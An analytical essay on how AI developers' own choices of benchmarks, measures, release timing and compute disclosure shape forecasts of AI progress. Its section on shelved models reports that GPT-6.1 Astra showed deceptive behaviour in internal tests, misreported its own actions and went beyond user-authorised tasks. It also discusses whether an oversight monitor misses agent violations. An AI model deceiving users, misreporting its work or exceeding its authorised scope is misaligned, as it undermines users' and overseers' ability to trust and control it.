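OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra highlighted three tests on which the model scored at or near the maximum: 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Such scores show that a model has mastered a test but not how far its abilities extend beyond it, since two models with very different abilities could both score 100%.

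The same problem affects safety testing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Unless a developer in that position builds harder tests, it can go on publishing accurate results that no longer show progress. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to share strong results for marketing and recruitment, and warn that companies could omit weak ones.

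The timing of a result's publication can matter as much as the result. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but OpenAI published GPT-4's pretraining score only in November 2026, in a series that also showed much faster improvement during 2026. People making forecasts in summer 2026 did not have that series. A developer can also choose the period that a figure covers. When Anthropic disclosed how much of its research compute went to safety work, it reported a single week in July. Nothing suggests that the week was unusual, but only Anthropic could confirm that it was typical.

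### Measures that developers define themselves

Outside bodies at least design the tests for ARC-AGI-3 and the METR tasks, but when companies report the effect of AI on AI research, they often design the measure too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal this effect and that the evidence must come from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says access to such evidence depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases".

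Anthropic made one such release, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in September 2026. It covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The first measure, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, is the share of work that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

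Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which came from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI may do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where the AI counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings.

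The index is sensitive to where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. If a slightly more generous rater moved one in ten of those AL3 tasks up a level, the index would rise from 26% to over 32%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks a standard method and that using AI to judge AI-made work is risky. Still, if the same rater applied the same rules in both months, generous scoring could hardly account for the rise from under 1%. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that other companies could reproduce the index and have third parties validate the results.

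The index also does not measure speed. It can rise steeply without the pace of progress doubling, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its own pace. Suppose that the 26% is a share of working time, that Claude now finishes this work instantly, and that everything else takes as long as before. Research then takes 74% of the time it used to, so it is only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). AI help with the remaining work would raise this figure, and time spent checking Claude's output would lower it. A company can emphasise either the steep rise in the index or the lack of a sustained doubling, whichever suits its audience.

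The oversight figures have a similar weakness. In August Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that violations are rare or that the monitor misses most of them. To tell which, someone would have to plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches.

OpenAI went further and announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern". The term means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Whether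 that fits the milestone depends on how much intervention "under human direction" allows. A forecasting question about when OpenAI would reach the milestone would have resolved according to the company's reading of its own definition.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that involves no prompts or harness. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. For a test text of N tokens, let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on:

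log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to this power, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki gives log-perplexities, and the second column below lists the corresponding perplexities, on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
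| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Further new abilities, which he cannot predict |

He proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. This would be a threshold trigger, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

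Perplexity has advantages as an input. The model can't cheat, the tester doesn't have to find prompts that bring out its abilities, and anyone with the model and the text can repeat the calculation. But a developer that wanted to stay within a limit would still have several ways to do so.

A company with its own private test set could worsen its model's score by picking text that the model predicts badly, or by training it on less text of that kind. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of its own code, kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI acknowledges that developers use different test sets and training data, which makes comparison difficult.

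It could also change the tokens. Suppose a model gives a text of 1,000 characters a total probability of e^−200. If its tokens average four characters, the text has 250 tokens and the log-perplexity is 200 / 250 = 0.80. If they average five, the text has 200 tokens and the log-perplexity is 1.00. The model predicts the text equally well in both cases, but the second version appears to be further behind than GPT-3.5. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens fixes this problem. Both versions then score 0.29 bits per byte if each character takes one byte.

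The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, in favour of bits per byte. Suleyman also showed that companies can compare results directly. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, divided into tokens the same way, and got 0.819. He called this access a special case. Giving all companies such access would create a new problem, because any company that has the test text can train on it. But if only one company has the text, nobody else can check its score.

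A third way would be to improve the model after pretraining. OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in the published series despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit on perplexity alone would have captured almost none of that progress. A developer could comply fully with such a limit by stopping pretraining just short of it and putting the rest of its compute into reasoning.

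The rule would also have to say when to measure, because perplexity falls as pretraining continues and a company could report the higher score of an earlier version. Nobody knows the lowest possible score on a given text. OpenAI expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in score will bring larger gains in ability, so limits set at equal intervals of perplexity would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

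For these reasons, perplexity is more useful for tracking one company's progress over time than as the sole basis of a limit for all of them. Even for OpenAI's own series, thezvi mentions that the scores may not correct for a change in how the company divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that there is little test text. OpenAI also has an advantage in any negotiation over the limit, because it knows its latest scores and roughly what its next model will achieve. Other companies know the same about their own models, but a regulator may not have this information for any company.

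OpenAI decided that the public benefit of disclosure outweighed what competitors would learn, so commercial secrecy evidently doesn't always rule out publication. thezvi urges Anthropic to publish its own scores, but says securities law may prevent this until 14 December 2026, when the quiet period after its stock-market flotation ends. Anthropic's scores could therefore be missing because of either strategy or legal caution.

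### When a developer judges its own threshold

Under the companies' voluntary frameworks, the developer that made all the choices above usually also decides whether its model has crossed a danger threshold. If a model scores close to the threshold, the company can run more tests, change the harness or give more weight to expert opinion, and stop when it is satisfied. It may do all this in good faith, but outsiders see only the company's verdict and a selection of scores, and have no other verdict for comparison.

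METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* identifies weaknesses in part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. The section covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR doubted the evidence from staff surveys because its earlier research had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to similar questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. These objections show that the report's evidence and reasoning did not fully support Anthropic's conclusion, but not that the conclusion was wrong.

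In one kind of case, companies apply the safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's February 2026 system card. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and in September it classified Astra at that level. This approach makes sense if missing a danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm. If the harm would be 50 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent it, a company should apply them as soon as it thinks the probability of danger is above 2%.

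A precautionary label is therefore weak evidence of ability. In that example, it shows only that the company's estimate was above 2%. A forecaster who treated the label's date as the date the model acquired the ability could place the event too early and draw the trend too steeply. Precaution also does not resolve the criticism when a company concludes that its model is below a threshold, which is where weak elicitation does the most harm.

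An outside opinion helps less if it relies on the developer's evidence. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, although it had no robust estimate of the model's time horizon. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well have been right, but forecasters should not treat it as independent confirmation of the trend, because it was partly based on that trend. OpenAI also had the right to review the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

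### What an outsider could check

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. They intend the metrics to be used together, since each has weaknesses that others can offset. They suggest that third parties start by estimating two of them, the number of researchers and the distribution of compute, from public sources. The table classifies all 14 metrics by where the evidence for each one is.

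| Metrics | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- |
| AI performance on research tasks; comparisons with human and mixed teams; tests for misaligned behaviour | Results for released models, by repeating the tests |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Partly, from released models and estimates of their compute |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Headcount and hiring, from sources such as LinkedIn; performance, hardly at all |
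| Distribution of compute between activities | Rough estimates from public sources |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Little, without the company's accounts |
| Staff surveys; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time | Little, without access to staff and records |
| Tests of oversight systems; defects in AI-made work; attempts by AI to subvert research; lists of what AI may do unsupervised | Little, without access to internal systems |

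Metrics that are easier to check are also hard to interpret. A company might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could hold steady or even rise as AI does more. Headcount also changes with funding and the job market. Repeating tests on released models avoids this problem, but it leaves out whatever the company has not yet released.

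Combining metrics makes it harder for a developer to steer the result. A developer could understate its automation by classifying most work as AL3. But the low index would need explaining if the developer's compute were also moving from experiments to running models for its own staff, and each researcher were producing far more than a year earlier. To keep automation looking low, the company would have to withhold or adjust several figures from different departments, some of which leave traces outside the company.

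Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics, and suggest that governments could publish industry-wide totals or averages. The candidates for confidential reporting are AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the distribution of compute, and compute as a share of spending. Averages protect each company's secrets, but they can hide a high figure at one company. If AI leads 60% of research at one developer and 10% at each of two others, the simple average is 27%. A trigger set at 50% for any single developer should take effect, but nobody who sees only the average would know.

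## Release plans and models kept inside the company

After testing a model, a developer decides when, or whether, to release it to the public, and many forecasting questions depend on that decision. Whether a company will release a named model by 31 October is a convenient question because anyone can check the answer, but the company can determine the answer by choosing the release date.

The probability of a release has two parts:

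P(release by the deadline) = P(model is ready) × P(company releases it, if ready)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a model will be ready by a deadline at 90%, and the chance that the company will release it by then if it is ready at 70%. The chance of a release by the deadline is then 63%. If the deadline passes without one, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the model was ready only from 90% to 73% (0.27 / 0.37), so the missed deadline is weak evidence that progress was slower than she expected. The company knows whether the model was ready. A good record on such questions shows mainly that she can predict executives' decisions, which is a different skill from predicting the technology.

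Government officials sometimes influence release decisions too. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic had already revoked access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive. A forecasting question about whether Anthropic would release Fable 5 by a certain date could therefore have a different answer from one about whether people could use it on that date.

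### How a lag distorts the trend

Suppose that the time horizon of a company's best internal model doubles every four months, and that the public sees each level L months later. If H is the internal time horizon at the start, then after t months:

internal time horizon = H × 2^(t/4)

public time horizon = H × 2^((t − L)/4)

If the internal frontier doubles every four months and models are released after a constant lag of L months, the public figure is lower than the internal one by a factor of 2^(L/4). With a six-month lag, the public frontier is about 2.8 times lower, but it still doubles every four months. A forecaster who doesn't know about the lag gets the speed of progress right but dates every internal milestone six months too late. If she learns the length of the lag, she can correct all her dates by moving them six months earlier.

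A growing lag does more damage. Suppose it is one month at the start of a year and seven months at the end. Internal models improve eightfold over the year, which is three doublings. The public starts the year seeing the level from one month before and ends it seeing the level from month five. Those two levels are only six months of progress apart, so the public frontier has risen 2.8-fold, or one and a half doublings, in 12 months. Its doubling time looks like eight months. In general, if the lag grows by g months every month:

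public doubling time = internal doubling time / (1 − g)

Here g is 0.5. If the lag instead shrank from seven months to one, g would be −0.5 and the public frontier would double every 2.7 months. Progress would then look faster than it was.

The table applies this to the invented rule, which makes safeguard Y compulsory if there is more than a 20% chance that a model, public or internal, will reach a 160-hour time horizon within a year. As before, the best public model has a time horizon of ten hours, and the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of four months.

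| Release lag | Forecast from public data | Forecast with the internal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 months away; 16% within a year | The same |
| Constant at six months | 16 months away; 16% | 10 months away; 69% |
| Grew from one month to seven over the past year | 32 months away; almost 0% | 9 months away; 77% |

The forecaster in the last row has extended the trend correctly, but the trend reflects the company's release decisions as well as its progress. She cannot tell a growing lag from a real slowdown using public data alone. If the rule counted only public models, her 32 months would be right as long as the lag kept growing at the same rate. But the company could release its best internal model at any time, and the public frontier would then rise about 3.4-fold in a day.

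A company could help by publishing the date its staff first used each model. Forecasters could then plot results against those dates and recover the true doubling time. They would still know nothing about models the company had not yet revealed, so the most recent part of the trend line would remain a guess.

### How long the lags have been

Few figures are public. Buck, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives three in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, apparently written in spring 2026. They measure different intervals.

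| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Public release | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | November 2023, when its forerunner Q* already existed | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | First deployment inside the company | Publication of test results | About 1 month |

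The intervals of 7, 10 and 1 months have starting points too different to show a trend towards openness. Only the Mythos interval starts with use inside the company. GPT-4 still needed further training and testing at the start of its seven-month interval, and Q* may have been much weaker than the o1 that OpenAI released.

The Mythos figure is also short because it ends when Anthropic published results. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on 7 April that the company gave the model only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of the same class of models, on 9 June. The lag was therefore about one month to the published results and about three months to the announcement of a public version.

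Forecasters can add a model to their charts as soon as they have results for it, but until they have access to the model, they must accept the developer's choice of tests, harness and elicitation. If a developer publishes results early and releases the model late, forecasters get the evidence sooner, but nobody outside the company can check it until the release.

### Models that the public may never get

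OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it had shelved the plan. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for telling users about its work. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new release date.

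Anyone who forecast an October release was wrong about the release, but not necessarily about how fast OpenAI was improving its models. Because OpenAI explained the delay, forecasters know that a newer model existed by late September, but not how much more it can do than GPT-6 Astra, which they would need to know to extend a trend.

Infobae reports that OpenAI still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back in its 18 November statement. The release lag was therefore at least seven weeks by then. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A chart of public models would show this real interruption to its work and the release lag growing at the same time as a single slowdown.

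Six days after OpenAI's statement, Axios reported on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. According to Infobae, these people said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than those they offered to users. Some employees doubted that anyone could release such models safely. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some staff wanted the companies to stop training new models.

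Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model is not safe merely because the public cannot use it, and that the company might delay or withhold releases even if doing so hurt the company, according to Daily Sabah. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. In the two outlets' accounts, neither spokesperson addressed the size of the capability gap. Infobae notes that neither company has announced that it will stop releasing its models.

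With so many sources, the gap is unlikely to be invented. But employees who take their fears to a journalist may be more alarmed than their colleagues, and "far more capable" could mean one doubling or four. The companies' mathematical work offers some evidence that doesn't depend on the sources' judgement. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, an unreleased research version of Claude reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. If the proofs are correct, they show the minimum these models can do in mathematics, but they reveal little about the models' other abilities or how much help the models had.

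Forecasters have the developer's own account of one internal model. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The model was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though the jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release.

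The gap Anthropic documented in August was therefore real but smaller than the one Axios' sources described in November. Both accounts could be accurate, since they are three months apart and may concern different models. Model 2 also shows that a company can keep a model internal indefinitely. A chart of public releases will then never include it, even though the company's staff may have used it to build the models that do appear.

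### What an insider knows

Buck tried to estimate the advantage of working inside a frontier developer. His median guess is that joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful to him as seeing now everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months.

The figure is low partly because each employee sees the secrets of only one company, and companies restrict what their own staff can see. Buck thinks a technical employee knows more than half of what a chief executive knows and an outside researcher like him does not. Most of what he can't see is commercially sensitive, and he doubts that much of it matters for safety. Insiders can also be wrong about what is coming. The public reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was better than most staff at American companies seem to have expected.

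Buck offers 2.5 months as a guess and says he isn't very sure of it. It is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked, but he would like someone to do a proper survey. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because he regularly talks to researchers at the companies and some tell him things that sound like important leaks. A forecaster without those contacts would gain more from going inside a company.

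The estimate also covers more than forecasters need. Buck asked what would help him make AI go well, and he considers companies' safety methods insiders' most important knowledge. He ranks knowledge of model capabilities second, and thought that staff no longer got it much sooner than outsiders because companies were releasing models soon after testing them. He ranks algorithms last, but thinks that one of his examples would have helped outsiders predict progress. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data, before DeepMind published them.

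Even a lag of 2.5 months could determine whether a forecast reaches its trigger. In the invented example, a lag that long would put a model with a 160-hour time horizon 13.5 months away instead of 16, and would raise the forecast from 16% to 35%, well above the 20% trigger. A lag of about 19 days would be enough to reach 20% because the forecast starts so close to it, and a forecast further below its trigger would need a longer lag.

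Buck expected competition to reduce the advantage in the near term, since a company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a rival. He warned that the advantage might later grow if one company pulled ahead, perhaps because its AI had sped up its research. That company would face less pressure to release anything, and its staff might stop gossiping. If research sped up, the same delay would also hide more progress. Progress over 2.5 months is a factor of 1.5 at one doubling every four months and 2.4 at one every two months.

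Events since spring fit the warning better than the near-term expectation, though not for the reason he gave. In August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model over such concerns. Within two months OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety concerns seem to have lengthened release lags while OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing closely.

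### Leaks, rivals and open-weight models

Outsiders may learn about unreleased models and release plans even when companies don't disclose them. Fortune, as cited by SmarterX, reported that details of Mythos became public before Anthropic announced it because the company had left them in an unsecured data store. The Information learned of OpenAI's plan for a limited release in June from a memo to staff. Buck often hears about one company from friends at another. On the day Anthropic announced its restricted release of Mythos, a source told Axios that OpenAI was finalising a similar model.

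Leaks like these are more likely to reveal that a model exists than what it can do. A forecaster who hears one might allow for a hidden model but still not know whether its time horizon is 12 hours or 40. Buck hears rumours that most members of a forecasting panel would not, and a company with better security or more loyal staff would leak less. A forecaster who hears nothing therefore has the problem, described earlier, of interpreting silence, and must also guess how likely each company is to leak.

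Competition keeps outsiders informed only if at least one leading company keeps releasing its best models. While OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was holding back Model 2, each company's public models were a poor guide to the other's internal ones. If both adopted the internal-use policy their staff were reportedly discussing, neither would force the other to reveal anything.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a more dependable source. Buck thinks they are not far behind closed models, despite less compute and worse data, and that outsiders can learn much from them about how developers train models. They give forecasters a level that the leading companies have almost certainly passed. But he thinks their developers probably relied heavily on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If the leading companies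 kept their best models inside, outsiders could not distil them, and open-weight models might fall further behind. A forecaster who assumed a constant gap would then underestimate the frontier.

### Betting on release dates

Prediction markets can show whether private information about releases reaches public forecasts. In early 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

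The financial data platform Unusual Whales then looked for similar cases on Polymarket, a prediction market where traders use pseudonyms but their trades are visible on a public blockchain. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (trading accounts) as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Many concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the browser's launch, 13 wallets with no trading history together bet $309,486 on the correct outcome.

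These are suspicions. Unusual Whales chose the wallets by features such as account age, trading history and bet size, and nothing public connects any of them to the dismissed employee. A fair test would count the new wallets that lost as well as those that won, including those that bet on launches that never happened. Some of the traders may also have read a leak. Still, the 13 wallets are hard to dismiss as coincidence. If even a few belonged to insiders, private information was influencing a public forecast before the announcement.

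Research on how much insiders move prices is inconclusive. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which found that 3.14% of them, about 54,000, drive most of the process by which prices come to reflect information. The study flagged only 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on non-public information, so most of the 54,000 may just belong to good forecasters.

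Nechepurenko himself tried to measure how much of the price change came before the public could observe the event:

share = (price just before the event − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

If a contract opens at 30 cents, reaches 65 cents just before the event and pays a dollar, the score is 50%. He started with 12,708 markets on military, regulatory and corporate events but could calculate the score for only 88. The score held up for only 12 of those when he slightly changed the assumed time of the event. The median score was negative in every group, meaning that prices had typically moved away from the true answer. This is partly because a contract on whether something will happen by a deadline loses value each day that it doesn't happen, which can hide the effect of informed trading. His preprint shows how difficult leakage is to measure, and it gives little evidence either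 way on whether insiders usually correct prices.

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed trading because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him and contrasts his view with that of Kalshi, a rival market that bans insider trading. Coplan has a point, because if employees had bet on a launch three months ahead, everyone else could have learned something useful from the price that the employer had chosen not to tell them.

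But a bet placed 40 hours before a launch comes too late for any regulator to plan around, and it may drive away people whose forecasts are useful earlier. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites an argument by Joseph Stiglitz and Grossman, who also helped derive the unravelling result, that prices cannot reflect all information if gathering it takes time or money, because nobody would then profit from gathering it. On a market about AI releases, outsiders have to do research to estimate the date, while employees learn it at work. If the outsiders keep losing to employees in the last two days, they have less reason to do the research. An employee with some control over the schedule could also bet on a delay and then cause one.

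Companies and prosecutors are now discouraging such trades. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI has explicitly banned employees from using confidential information to bet on these markets, but that few of the more than 100 organisations Semafor contacted had explicit rules. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reports that American prosecutors have charged a Google engineer with using confidential search data to make over $1.2 million on Polymarket. He has asked the court to dismiss the charges. If these measures work, prices will contain less private information, and developers will have more control over what forecasters know.

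An accurate market price for a model's release date can still mislead people about capability. An OpenAI employee who knew in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its safety tests could have bet against an October release. The price would have fallen, and it would have been accurate about the date. But a regulator who treated that price as a measure of progress would have concluded that OpenAI was further from a more advanced model, when it already had one.

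## Compute: what is withheld, what outsiders can estimate and what an audit could add

Even a model that is never released needs chips and electricity, so compute can give outsiders evidence of progress without a release. "Compute" can refer to three quantities that people often confuse. The first is the compute used in the final training run, which produces the finished model. Research compute includes that run and the experiments, abandoned attempts and data generation behind it. Inference compute is used to run a finished model for customers or the company's own staff, and some of it is also research, as when staff use a model to write code for the next one. A developer can shift compute between these uses, so a forecaster who knows only one of the three figures can easily misjudge the others.

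### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on whether they disclose particular facts about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

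Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and xAI scored only 14. But most of the companies in both editions also lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. A change in how the data was collected may explain some of these losses too. In 2024 every company had to submit a report on itself, whereas in 2025 Wan and colleagues had to gather the information for six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic. These changes make the size of the fall less certain than its direction.

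A company can become much more transparent overall while withdrawing the figure that forecasters most want. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model. In 2025 it no longer disclosed its training compute, a change that doesn't depend on how the index is scored. Its total score that year was still 66, up from 25 in 2023.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, they will tend to disclose the information that does them the least harm, and they are unlikely to start with compute figures, which are useful to rivals.

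### Estimating a training run

Outsiders can estimate some of what is missing. If they have information about the hardware, Epoch AI and others use this formula:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The table lists the inputs for a hypothetical run on Nvidia H100 chips. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

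| Input | Best estimate | 90% range | Possible source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | 50,000 | 40,000 to 62,500 | Press reports, size of the site |
| Training time | 60 days (5.18 million seconds) | 48 to 75 days | Staff remarks, release dates |
| Peak speed of each chip | 10^15 FLOP per second | Known | Manufacturer's specifications |
| Utilisation | 35% | 27% to 45.5% | Experience with other runs |

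Multiplying the best estimates gives about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To find the error, note that the chips and the time could each be wrong by a factor of 1.25 in either direction, and the utilisation by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

ln(combined factor) = √((ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.3)²) ≈ 0.41

The combined factor is e^0.41, or about 1.5, so the 90% range runs from 6.0 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider can be sure that this run passed the EU's threshold of 10^25, and can estimate a roughly 35% chance that it passed California's threshold of 10^26, assuming the error is lognormal.

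If the company then publishes the exact number of chips and dates, the range narrows to between 7.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, which still includes California's threshold. The company has accurately disclosed two of the three uncertain inputs, but a regulator still cannot tell whether the total exceeds the threshold. An outsider can also misjudge the total if she does not know whether the company used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because an H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

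A second method uses the model's size and training data instead of its hardware. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. When both methods give similar answers, as they do here, an outsider can be more confident in each.

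### From electricity to chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of whole companies. OpenAI's capacity is easier to estimate than its competitors' because OpenAI has disclosed the total electrical power of the data centres it rents. Epoch converts that power into a number of chips using the specifications of Nvidia's servers and assumptions about which generations OpenAI had at the time. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

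| End of year | Power disclosed | Epoch's estimate, in H100-equivalents | Implied watts for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | About 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | About 400,000 | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | About 1.7 million | 1,100 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, and it falls because newer chips do more work per watt. A forecaster who applied the 2024 figure to 2025 would get 1.27 million H100-equivalents, a quarter too few, and would conclude that OpenAI's computing power had roughly tripled in a year. Epoch's estimates imply that it quadrupled.

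Estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity can be checked against its cloud computing bill, which press reports put at $16 billion for 2025. If its average capacity that year was halfway between the two year-end figures, it paid about $1.74 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI finds that combining the bill with plausible hourly prices gives a broadly similar estimate of capacity. The largest known omission is the inference Microsoft runs on its own Azure service using OpenAI's models. Including it would add about 25%, or 50% at most, for a total of 2.1 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch describes all these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

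The evidence for other companies is thinner. Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's capacity depends partly on a guess in a leaked internal memo from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only just over 40% of OpenAI's. Scaling OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents by these two ratios gives about 1.25 million and 0.7 million for Anthropic. Epoch settles on one million or more, suggesting that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year.

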